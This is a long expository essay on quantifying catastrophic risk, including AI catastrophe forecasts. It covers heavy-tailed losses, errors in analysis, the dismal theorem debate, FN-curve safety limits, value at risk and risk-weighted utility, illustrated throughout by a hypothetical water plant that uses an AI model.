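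To judge expert estimates, it would help to know how well calibrated the experts are. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Nobody has a track record of calibrated forecasts about AI catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues cite research on long-range forecasting in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. The two groups can't both be well calibrated, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved fairly soon, and the experts know more about the technology.

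Comparisons with other forecasts don't settle the matter either. Forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi figures, but they set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but for an estimate of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%.

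Five years without a catastrophe would do little to settle the dispute over the experts' estimates. Suppose none of the 18 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of this outcome was only 15%, so it would count somewhat against the experts. If the risks overlapped completely, the probability was nearly 80%, and the experts could fairly say they had expected it. Nobody asked them how much the risks overlap, so it is unclear which probability is closer to what their estimates imply. A future study could easily improve on this by also asking for the chance of any catastrophe at all.

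Jackson and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on what the "state of the art" in AI risk modelling is, although the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use it. They want the process to include independent evaluators and institutions that keep the models up to date. Independence may be hard to arrange in so small a field. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, whose method it compares with the alternative, and its lead author is also one of the many co-authors of the Delphi study.

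The steps in a chain are easier to check than the final product. The water plant could hire a security firm to try to break into its office network and cross into the control system, then compare the firm's success rate with the experts' estimates. It could repeat the test with the firm using the latest AI, which would directly measure what SaferAI's panel had to infer from benchmark scores. The plant could not learn from these tests how many real attackers there will be next year, and that number multiplies all the other factors.

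## Do calculated averages understate rare disasters?

Critics of the risk formula often say that it understates rare disasters. Some mean that a disaster deserves more weight than its average loss. Others make a factual claim, that the expected loss analysts calculate is usually lower than the true one. This could happen because the record of past losses is short, the analysis contains a mistake, or the analyst treats an uncertain parameter as known.

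### Short records

A short record tends to understate the average when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are common enough to dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which has a smallest loss m and an exponent a. The chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)ᵃ

The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. The average loss is m × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With an exponent of 1.1, it is 11 times the smallest loss. To find how much of this average comes from the rarest losses:

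1. Let h be the size that only a share q of losses exceed. Setting (m/h)ᵃ = q gives h = m × q^(−1/a). For the rarest 1 in 1,000, h is about 534 times the smallest loss.
2. Multiply each loss above h by its probability and add up the results. The total is a/(a − 1) × mᵃ × h^(1−a).
3. Divide by the average, which leaves (h/m)^(1−a).
4. Replace h with its value from the first step:

share of the expected loss = q^((a−1)/a)

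For q = 0.001 and a = 1.1, the share is 0.001^0.091, or about 53%. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same formula for wealth and calculates that the richest 20% of Americans hold about 86% of the country's wealth.

A record of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of the losses that make up this 53%. A record that does contain one probably still lacks the largest ones, which are rarer than about 1 in 2 million and account for half of the 53%.

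Suppose the smallest loss is 10,000 dollars and the true average is 110,000. A typical record of 1,000 losses has an average of only about 60,000 dollars, and about ten records in eleven have averages below the true one. The rest contain an enormous loss, which makes their averages too high. The errors cancel over a very large number of records, so the method is statistically unbiased, but an analyst has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

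Collecting more data reduces the error only slowly. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated records with the same exponent of 1.1, where the largest 1% of losses should make up 66% of the total. They made up 41% on average in records of 1,000 losses, and only 61% in records of 100 million. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that with a similar exponent, about 1.13, an average needs 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

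### The average epidemic

It is harder to establish whether real disasters behave like this. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million but the median was only 76,000, and the Black Death alone caused more than a third of the deaths. They estimated an exponent of about 0.6, which would make the average infinite, but the true average must be finite because no epidemic can kill more people than exist.

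To get a finite average, they rescaled the death tolls so that a toll equal to the world's population became infinite, while realistic tolls hardly changed. They then fitted a Pareto-type curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and converted the curve back into real deaths. The corrected average was 7 million, about 40% above the recorded one. For wars, Taleb (2020) reports in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that he and Cirillo estimated an average at least three times the recorded one.

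The physicist Álvaro Corral disputes the curve in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fits the same epidemics with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve and the average is always finite. This distribution fits well, and artificial data drawn from it look just like the real data in the tests that Cirillo and Taleb used. A Pareto tail adequately describes only the 21 largest epidemics, and even there the estimated exponent keeps rising as the cutoff rises, as it would if the true curve were log-normal.

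This is a good argument against an infinite average, but it doesn't show that the recorded average is right. Corral's fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths. More than half of that comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, but leaving those out still gives about 11 million, more than twice the recorded average. Both curves therefore suggest that the recorded average is too low, though they disagree about how much. Neither is much use for predicting the next epidemic, because medicine and travel have changed a great deal since the Black Death.

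Error B at the water plant always costs 100 million dollars, so its losses have no tail of this kind. In a more realistic version, the harm would range from cloudy water on one street to a poisoned city. A plant that averaged the costs of its past contaminations could easily have recorded only minor ones, and its average would then understate the expected loss.

### Mistakes in the analysis

The rate of error B, once in 1,000 years, comes from a calculation that could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report only gives the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, the full probability is:

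P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the plant's analysis is wrong and that the true rate is then 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years. The expected rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059 a year

This is about six times the calculated rate. The expected loss rises from 100,000 to 590,000 dollars a year, and 85% of the new figure comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Error A needs no correction because the plant counts those errors instead of calculating them.

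Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as well make a calculated probability too high as too low when the probability is ordinary, but not when it is very small. Very small probabilities have far more room to rise than to fall. Suppose the calculated rate is 0.001, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is 50 times that and a 5% chance that it is a fiftieth of it. The expected rate is then 0.0034, more than three times the calculated one.

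Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A model can also leave something out. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

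These figures help estimate the chance that an analysis is wrong, but not the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong. The rate of 0.05 for error B is invented. If a mistake meant a rate of only 0.002, the expected rate would be 0.0011, barely above the calculated one. The formula therefore can't establish that a calculated risk is too low by any particular factor. An expert who has already raised an estimate to allow for mistakes should not use the formula to raise it again.

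A mistake can even make a risk look larger than it is. Before the RHIC particle accelerator opened in New York state, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far higher than the estimated chance of disaster. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument used the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. Their corrected limit was 1 in a trillion, about 2,000 times lower than the original.

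The plant can reduce this doubt but never remove it, since no argument is certain. If a second team reaches the same rate by a different method, and each team independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. The expected rate of error B falls from 0.0059 to about 0.0015. Two teams that use the same faulty sensor data would not provide this reassurance.

### Uncertain parameters

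Even with the right method, an analyst can understate the average loss by using a best guess for an uncertain number. Suppose the best guess for the exponent of a Pareto distribution is 1.5 and the smallest loss is again 10,000 dollars, which gives an average loss of 30,000 dollars. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the average is either 60,000 or 22,500 dollars, and the expected loss is 41,250 dollars. The best guess gives too low an answer because the heavier tail at 1.2 raises the average more than the lighter tail at 1.8 lowers it.

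The economist Martin Weitzman took this idea to its limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presents what he calls the dismal theorem. It concerns harm to people's welfare, so it weights losses by how much they hurt. Leaving aside discounting for time, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let Y be its natural logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common model its value is C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much when consumption has halved.
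2. Suppose Y follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a known standard deviation s. The average value of an extra unit is then e^(η²s²/2), which is finite.
3. In reality, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the values that s might have turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution. It looks similar in the middle, but its tails shrink much more slowly.
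4. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with the size of the fall in Y, while the probability shrinks only as a power of it. The value grows faster, so the average is infinite, however many observations there are.

With η = 2, the average value in step 2 is e^(2s²), which rises extremely fast:

| Standard deviation s | Average value of an extra unit |
|---|---|
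| 0.2 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | about 3,000 |
| 3 | about 66 million |

A one-in-a-million chance that s is 3 would therefore add 66 to the average, which is 1.08 when s is 0.2. An analyst who used only the best estimate of s, 0.2, would miss nearly all of the expected harm.

Weitzman doesn't believe anyone should pay an infinite amount to prevent climate change, so he makes the average finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth 10,000 times as much as today. Raising that value to 1,000 times lowers the floor to 0.1% and makes the extra unit worth a million times as much as today. The average therefore depends heavily on a floor that nobody knows how to set. He thinks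 any other way of cutting off the tail has the same problem, unless there is good reason to believe total damage is limited.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He objected to the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that reasoned this way would pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance of impact.

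He also shows that a heavy tail alone isn't enough. In his simplified version, consumption has a Pareto tail with an exponent k, and the average value of an extra unit is infinite only if:

η ≥ k + 1

To estimate k, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, k was 4.2, so the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 5.2. For falls of more than 70%, k was about 2.4, which lowers the required risk aversion to about 3.4. Both are higher than the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. Nordhaus concludes that nobody has yet found a case where the theorem applies.

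The estimate for the most extreme falls is uncertain, because it has a standard error of 0.75 and the worst observations all come from Liberia. If k were two standard errors lower, the theorem would apply at a risk aversion of 1.9, just below Weitzman's value. The data are also better evidence about national disasters than about global ones, because a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and get help from them, which wouldn't be possible in a worldwide collapse.

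Nordhaus also believes, based on past climates, that doubling carbon dioxide could cause at most around 12°C of warming. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument and answered that even if warming has a limit, nobody knows how much damage such extreme warming would do. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. Nordhaus accepts the basic idea too, agreeing that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

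He offers a practical way to check whether a calculated average understates rare disasters. An analyst planning for earthquakes starts with those that happen at least once in 100 years, then adds 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes in turn to see whether the best policy stops changing. For the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, including losses down to a probability of 1 in 1,000 captures 47% of the average. Going down to 1 in a million captures 72%, and 1 in a billion captures 85%. The total settles only after the analyst has included losses that no record is likely to contain. For a single water plant it settles much sooner, because the harm is limited to what one city can lose.

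### Shuttles and reactors

Estimates could be too low for all these reasons, but finding out whether they *are* requires comparing them with events. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in an appendix to the official accident report that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 missions.

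| Estimated chance per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | about 39% |

The managers' estimate was too low by a factor of roughly 1,500. The engineers' estimate fits the record well, although two losses are also consistent with rates from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20. The engineers had no long record to work from either and, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, no large statistical trials in the *Challenger* case. An expected loss based on their judgement would still have been about right, so the shuttle is stronger evidence against the NASA managers' estimate than against the formula.

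The record for nuclear reactors is more ambiguous. The Reactor Safety Study calculated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and major accidents have at least partly melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is five times the calculated number of melted cores, but only three separate accidents, because the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If the expected number of accidents is one, the chance of three or more is about 8%.

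The study also covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American water-cooled power reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number was a quarter of a melt, and the chance of at least one was about 22%. The calculated rate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but the record doesn't rule it out. Fukushima is clearer evidence of a different fault. Multiplying the rate per reactor by the number of reactors gives the right average number of melts, but it leaves out the possibility that three reactors melt down at once.

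Famous failures are also a biased sample, because a disaster exposes an estimate that was too low, but usually nothing happens to expose one that was too high. If error B actually happened once in 100,000 years instead of once in 1,000, the operators would almost certainly never find out. A fairer test would combine many estimates. If analysts calculated a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year for each of 500 unrelated accidents, about five should happen in ten years. Thirty would show that the estimates were too low on the whole, and none would suggest that they were too high.

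Estimates are sometimes too high, often because an analyst is trying to be careful. When the water plant used the upper limit from a year without error B as its estimate, the expected loss came out 3,000 times too high. Nordhaus finds a similar fault in Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman took from each of 22 studies the temperature that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and averaged these temperatures. Nordhaus illustrates the problem with two groups of data, one with 10 observations and the other with 10,000. Averaging the two groups' upper limits gives 0.36, but pooling the data gives 0.02, because the small group hardly affects the pooled result. Some faults in the Reactor Safety Study made its estimates too high, and others made them too low.

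### Are losses from AI heavy-tailed?

No existing record of AI losses can show whether calculated averages understate rare disasters. Incident databases mostly count events without measuring the losses they caused. Even 72 epidemics with estimated death tolls were too few to distinguish a Pareto tail from a log-normal one.

Some writers assume a heavy tail. Navaie treats "fat-tailed" risk as a premise in his proposal for stricter standards in AI safety research. He cites Cirillo and Taleb's paper in support, but that paper is about epidemics. He also acknowledges that AI alignment research lacks the base rates that insurers use. Carpenter and colleagues say that the tails are unknown for every type of AI catastrophe they list, including disruption of critical infrastructure and energy systems. Their own model assumes that the average loss is finite.

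In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive a heavy-tailed distribution of harm from a model of how the harm arises. The model has a randomly varying control parameter, such as computing power or the strength of an attack. Harm occurs only when this parameter passes a critical threshold. The system then jumps to a new state, and the harm grows as a power of the distance past the threshold. Perrier concludes that harm in this model has a Pareto-like tail.

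That conclusion depends on how the parameter varies. Suppose the harm is the square of the distance past the threshold. If the distance follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.2, the harm has an exponent of 1.1, and the most harmful 1 in 1,000 crossings account for 53% of the expected harm. If the distance follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, they account for only about 3%. The threshold is the same in both cases, so the heavy tail comes from the modeller's choice of distribution. The proof is also inconsistent, because it assumes in one place that harm grows without limit close to the threshold and in another that harm grows with distance from it. The paper contains no data on losses, and Perrier notes the "dearth of empirical data" on AI risk.

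The most relevant measurements are of how often models fail, not how much damage they do. Jones and colleagues found that a few rare queries can be far more likely than the rest to produce a dangerous answer, so a small test may miss most of the risk. This is evidence that tests can understate the likelihood of rare failures, but it doesn't show how large the losses would be, since a dangerous answer may harm nobody or a whole city.

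The argument for a heavy tail is stronger where harm can multiply. Taleb and colleagues show that if something grows exponentially, and its growth rate follows an exponential distribution, its final size has a Pareto tail. Malicious software that copies itself, or a group of AI agents that recruit one another, might behave like this. A wrong chlorine dose, however, doesn't spread from one city to the next. If 1,000 plants share a flawed model, they can all fail together, but the loss can't exceed 100 billion dollars because there are only 1,000 plants.

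Doubt about the analysis also affects the estimate for AI catastrophe differently from the estimate for error B. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If an expert says 10%, and there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1%, the corrected estimate is 9.1%. Correcting an estimate that high can easily raise or lower it, so Ord and colleagues' argument gives no general reason to think it too low.

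When AI damages infrastructure, the size of the loss may depend more on the infrastructure than on the AI. A blackout spreads through the grid in much the same way whether a model, an operator or a fallen tree caused it. Researchers can therefore study the tail of the loss distribution using past blackouts, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The shape of that tail isn't settled, though. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* left blackouts out of its list of power laws on the grounds that the evidence was too weak.

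## Should a catastrophe count for more than its expected loss?

Suppose the water plant has its probabilities right. Error A costs 100,000 dollars a year in small mistakes, and error B costs 100 million dollars once in 1,000 years. Their average yearly losses are then equal, so giving error B extra weight needs a justification other than an underestimated average. A dollar may matter more to someone who has few left, a loss may be permanent, or people may reasonably dislike risk itself. Only the last reason conflicts with averaging over outcomes.

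### Measuring the consequence properly

Utility is economists' word for how much an outcome matters to someone. An extra dollar adds less utility for people who have more (declining marginal utility, as in Weitzman's model), so losing 100 million dollars at once can do more harm than losing 100,000 dollars a thousand times.

Suppose that halving someone's wealth always does the same harm, however rich they are (economists call this logarithmic utility). If error A is a steady cost of 100,000 dollars a year, the comparison with error B depends on who pays:

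| Wealth of whoever bears the loss | Expected harm from error B, relative to error A |
|---|---|
| 10 billion dollars | 1.005 times |
| 1 billion dollars | 1.05 times |
| 200 million dollars | 1.4 times |
| 110 million dollars | 2.6 times |

A large insurer has almost no reason to treat the errors differently, but a small city that would lose nearly everything should fear error B much more. In both cases the analyst still multiplies each harm by its probability and adds the results. The only change is that C measures harm instead of dollars. Decision theorists call this expected utility.

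The same calculation can include permanent losses. If unsafe water permanently drives away residents and employers, and this costs the city another 150 million dollars over the following decades, then error B costs 250 million dollars and its expected loss is 250,000 dollars a year. An analyst who counted only the clean-up bill made a mistake in estimating C, rather than exposing a flaw in the formula. Human extinction is the extreme case because, for people who think future lives count, C then includes everything that later generations would have had.

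Neither argument shows that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents. The hundredth victim loses as much as the first. A single large accident can do additional harm by overwhelming hospitals or destroying a community, but an analyst can include those effects in C.

### Aversion to risk as such

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes even after measuring every consequence correctly. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), a summary of her book, she argues that rational decisions depend on utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk, while expected utility theory includes only the first two.

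Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Let p₂ be the probability of getting the second outcome or a better one, p₃ the probability of getting the third or better, and so on. The value of an option is:

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. In *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), r must rise continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the calculation gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has r(p) below p, and so gives less weight to improvements that might not happen.

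Take r(p) = p² and measure utility in dollars. In any year, the worst realistic outcome of error B is a loss of 100 million dollars, and the chance of avoiding it is 0.999:

−100,000,000 + 0.999² × 100,000,000 = −199,900 dollars

Error B now counts for about twice its expected loss. Error A counts for about 105,600 dollars, only slightly more than its average, because its yearly cost hardly varies. Squaring the probabilities means valuing an option as if the person had to live through two independent versions of the year and keep the worse one.

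The Allais paradox shows why no measure of utility can reproduce this. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Option 1 pays 1 million dollars whatever the number. Option 2 pays nothing on 1, 5 million on 2 to 11, and 1 million on 12 to 100. Most people take option 1. If the prize for 12 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, most people switch to option 2. The switch is inconsistent with expected utility, because the two options always pay the same as each other on 12 to 100, so that prize can't affect which is better. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that this mismatch with actual behaviour may not matter for a theory of how people *should* choose. The switch is consistent with Buchak's rule. If 5 million dollars is worth twice as much as 1 million, and r(p) = p², option 1 scores higher before the change (1 against 0.9901) and option 2 scores higher after it (0.02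 against 0.0121).

Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* mentions another reason to look beyond utility, a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person always turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, whatever their wealth. If declining marginal utility is the only explanation, they must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any amount, however large. The first refusal looks sensible but the second looks absurd, so some ordinary caution probably has another source.

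This is better evidence about how people feel than about how a regulator should decide. *Risk*, a chapter from a decision theory textbook, gives the standard argument for expected utility, which is that a good rule considers every outcome and weighs it in proportion to its probability. Buchak's rule also considers every outcome, but its result depends on how the decision-maker groups the risks. Each water plant has a risk-weighted loss of 199,900 dollars a year from error B when assessed alone. If a regulator assesses 1,000 independent plants together, the figure falls to about 152,000 dollars per plant because good and bad luck partly cancel out, even though the plants are no safer. An owner and a regulator with the same attitude to risk could therefore disagree about whether the same valve is worth buying.

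### Limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of chemical plants have written extra weight for large accidents into numerical limits. They use a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the consequence, and both axes are logarithmic. A regulator draws a straight limit line on the same graph and asks whether any part of the plant's curve rises above it:

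frequency of n or more deaths ≤ C / nᵃ

Here C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and the exponent a sets how steeply the line falls. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, another chapter of the online textbook, calls a line risk neutral if a = 1 (a slope of −1), because an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. With a slope of −2, such an accident must be 100 times as rare.

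The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites has a slope of −2 and allows n or more deaths at most 1/(1,000 × n²) times a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a single point instead. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Drawing a line with a slope of −1 through that point allows a comparison, though HSE does not fix a slope itself:

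| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended with slope −1 | Dutch criterion, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

For a site with only one possible accident, the line with a slope of −1 permits an average of one death per 100 years, however many people the accident kills. The Dutch line permits an average of one death per 10,000 years if the accident kills 10 people, but only one death per 100,000 years if it kills 100. If error B killed 50 people, its rate of once in 1,000 years would be five times the British limit and 2,500 times the Dutch one.

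These numbers have rather accidental origins. HSE took its limit from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It considers the limit directly applicable only to major industrial sites, so a waterworks that uses a language model is outside its intended scope. The Dutch developed their limit for filling stations that sell liquefied gas, then applied it to chemical plants of every size. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues point out in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that using one limit for all these plants ignores large differences in the cost of reducing risk. They also explain that the Netherlands limits large accidents, as well as each person's risk of death, because one accident with many deaths can shock a nation while many small accidents pass almost unnoticed. TU Delft attributes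 the steep slope to public aversion to large numbers of deaths.

Extending such lines to AI catastrophes gives very strict limits. With a slope of −1, the British limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 million a year, though nobody designed it for accidents of that size. By comparison, the Delphi experts' figure of 10% over five years is about 2% a year, but some of the catastrophes they had in mind would kill far fewer than a million people.

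In practice, both countries apply their numerical limits flexibly. HSE's policy, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, is not to force companies to reduce a risk that is a concern only because many people could die at once. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains that the Dutch value was never a hard legal limit either. An official evaluation found that FN-curves did not match how administrators and citizens think about danger. Under a law in force since January 2024, Dutch planners instead map the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still consider the chance of ten or more deaths, and some authorities have kept the old value. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows that exceeding this value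 in South Holland leads to extra requirements and, if these are not enough, a political decision.

Limit lines also have a logical flaw. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that they can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. One reason is that the result depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Suppose the limit on accidents that kill n or more people is 0.01/n a year. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people 1.1 times in 10,000 years fails, although it averages 0.011 deaths a year. A plant whose curve runs 1% below the line from 1 death to 1,000 passes, although it averages 0.074 deaths a year, almost seven times as many.

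Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems, each allowed at most 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths. One kills 10 people once every 10 years and the other kills 100 people once every 100 years, so each is exactly at its limit. If the criterion were consistent, the pair would be exactly at its joint limit of 2/n. But together they cause 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against a joint limit of 0.2, and 0.01 with 100 or more deaths, against a joint limit of 0.02. Their combined rate is never more than 55% of the joint limit. Two such systems could each exceed their own limit by half and still pass when a regulator assessed them as one.

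Evans and Verlander would rather minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. This still allows extra weight for large accidents. A regulator who thinks 100 deaths at once are 10,000 times as bad as one death can enter 10,000 as the consequence and then average as usual. Others can then challenge the weighting, and combining two sites no longer changes the verdict.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

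Banks and insurers describe bad years with measures such as value at risk and expected shortfall. At the 99% level, value at risk is the loss that a company will not exceed in 99% of years, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1%. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends using such measures to compare a process with and without AI, because AI may reduce everyday errors while adding a small chance of a very large failure.

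TU Delft describes a further measure from Dutch flood policy, which adds three standard deviations to the average number of deaths. Applied to dollars, these measures give the following results for one year at the water plant:

| Measure | Error A | Error B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| Value at risk, 99% | about 124,000 dollars | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | about 127,500 dollars | 10 million dollars |
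| Value at risk, 99.95% | about 134,000 dollars | 100 million dollars |
| Expected shortfall, 99.95% | about 137,000 dollars | about 100 million dollars |
| Average plus three standard deviations | about 130,000 dollars | about 9.6 million dollars |

Value at risk at the 99% level makes error B look harmless, because 999 years in 1,000 pass without it. A manager who had to keep value at risk low could replace a model that makes error A with one that makes error B, and would appear to have eliminated the risk. Perrier notes that critics of value at risk object that it ignores the shape of the losses beyond the cut-off.

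Expected shortfall does reflect error B, but less precisely than the table suggests. The worst 1% of years contain every error B and many years without one, so the figure of 10 million is the expected loss divided by 0.01. An error that cost 1 billion dollars once in 10,000 years would have the same expected shortfall at 99%. To distinguish the two errors, the plant would have to measure losses much further into the tail, where its estimates are weakest.

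The two errors have the same expected loss. Value at risk at 99% ranks error A as worse, while all the other measures rank error B as worse, but by very different margins. B is about twice as bad as A under the risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², and almost 80 times as bad under expected shortfall at 99%. A plant could therefore justify very different safety budgets by choosing between these measures.

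### The case against extra weight

Giving disasters extra weight can lead to more deaths. Suppose a plant can afford only one of two equally priced safeguards. The first prevents an accident that would kill 100 people once in 10,000 years, which saves an average of 0.01 lives a year. The second prevents accidents that kill one worker every 20 years, which saves 0.05. If harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, as a slope of −2 implies, the first safeguard scores 1 and the second 0.05, so the plant buys the first. If 1,000 plants follow the same rule, about 40 more people die each year than if they had all bought the second, though few of these single deaths make the news.

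Supporters of extra weight can answer that the public would willingly accept the 40 deaths to avoid the larger accident. That may be true, but somebody should then ask the public directly, and the question should mention those deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that fear is a good guide to such choices. He uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and almost forget how likely it is. In one experiment he cites, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay 7 dollars to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only 10 dollars to avoid a 99% chance. A regulator who followed these preferences would spend 70% as much on the 1% risk as on the 99% risk.

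After four young people died in a canoeing accident in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for adventure activities, although officials acknowledged that the historical risk of death was low. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats this as a legitimate response to public concern. It also reports the objection that rules based on worst cases systematically overestimate risks, alarm people unnecessarily and achieve their benefits at disproportionate cost. But HSE believes society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood", a limit that cost-benefit analysis can't set.

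Sunstein mainly argues against letting vivid images determine how much weight a catastrophe gets. His argument has less force against a fixed rule such as the Dutch criterion, which requires an estimate of frequency. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against some catastrophes.

If C has no upper limit, even ordinary expected value can give disasters far too much influence. Suppose 10³⁰ people will live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ then saves 10¹⁰ lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. If a consultant persuaded the water plant that its model had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of causing human extinction, the consultant could justify spending the plant's whole budget on that risk and nothing on error A. Philosophers call a rule fanatical if tiny probabilities of vast outcomes can dominate it. Adding extra weight for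 catastrophes makes the problem worse.

One remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, finds such cut-offs throughout American risk regulation, and the new Dutch maps have one too. The 2020 guidance left out accidents less likely than 1 in a billion a year, though officials were still discussing whether to raise the cut-off to 1 in 100 million.

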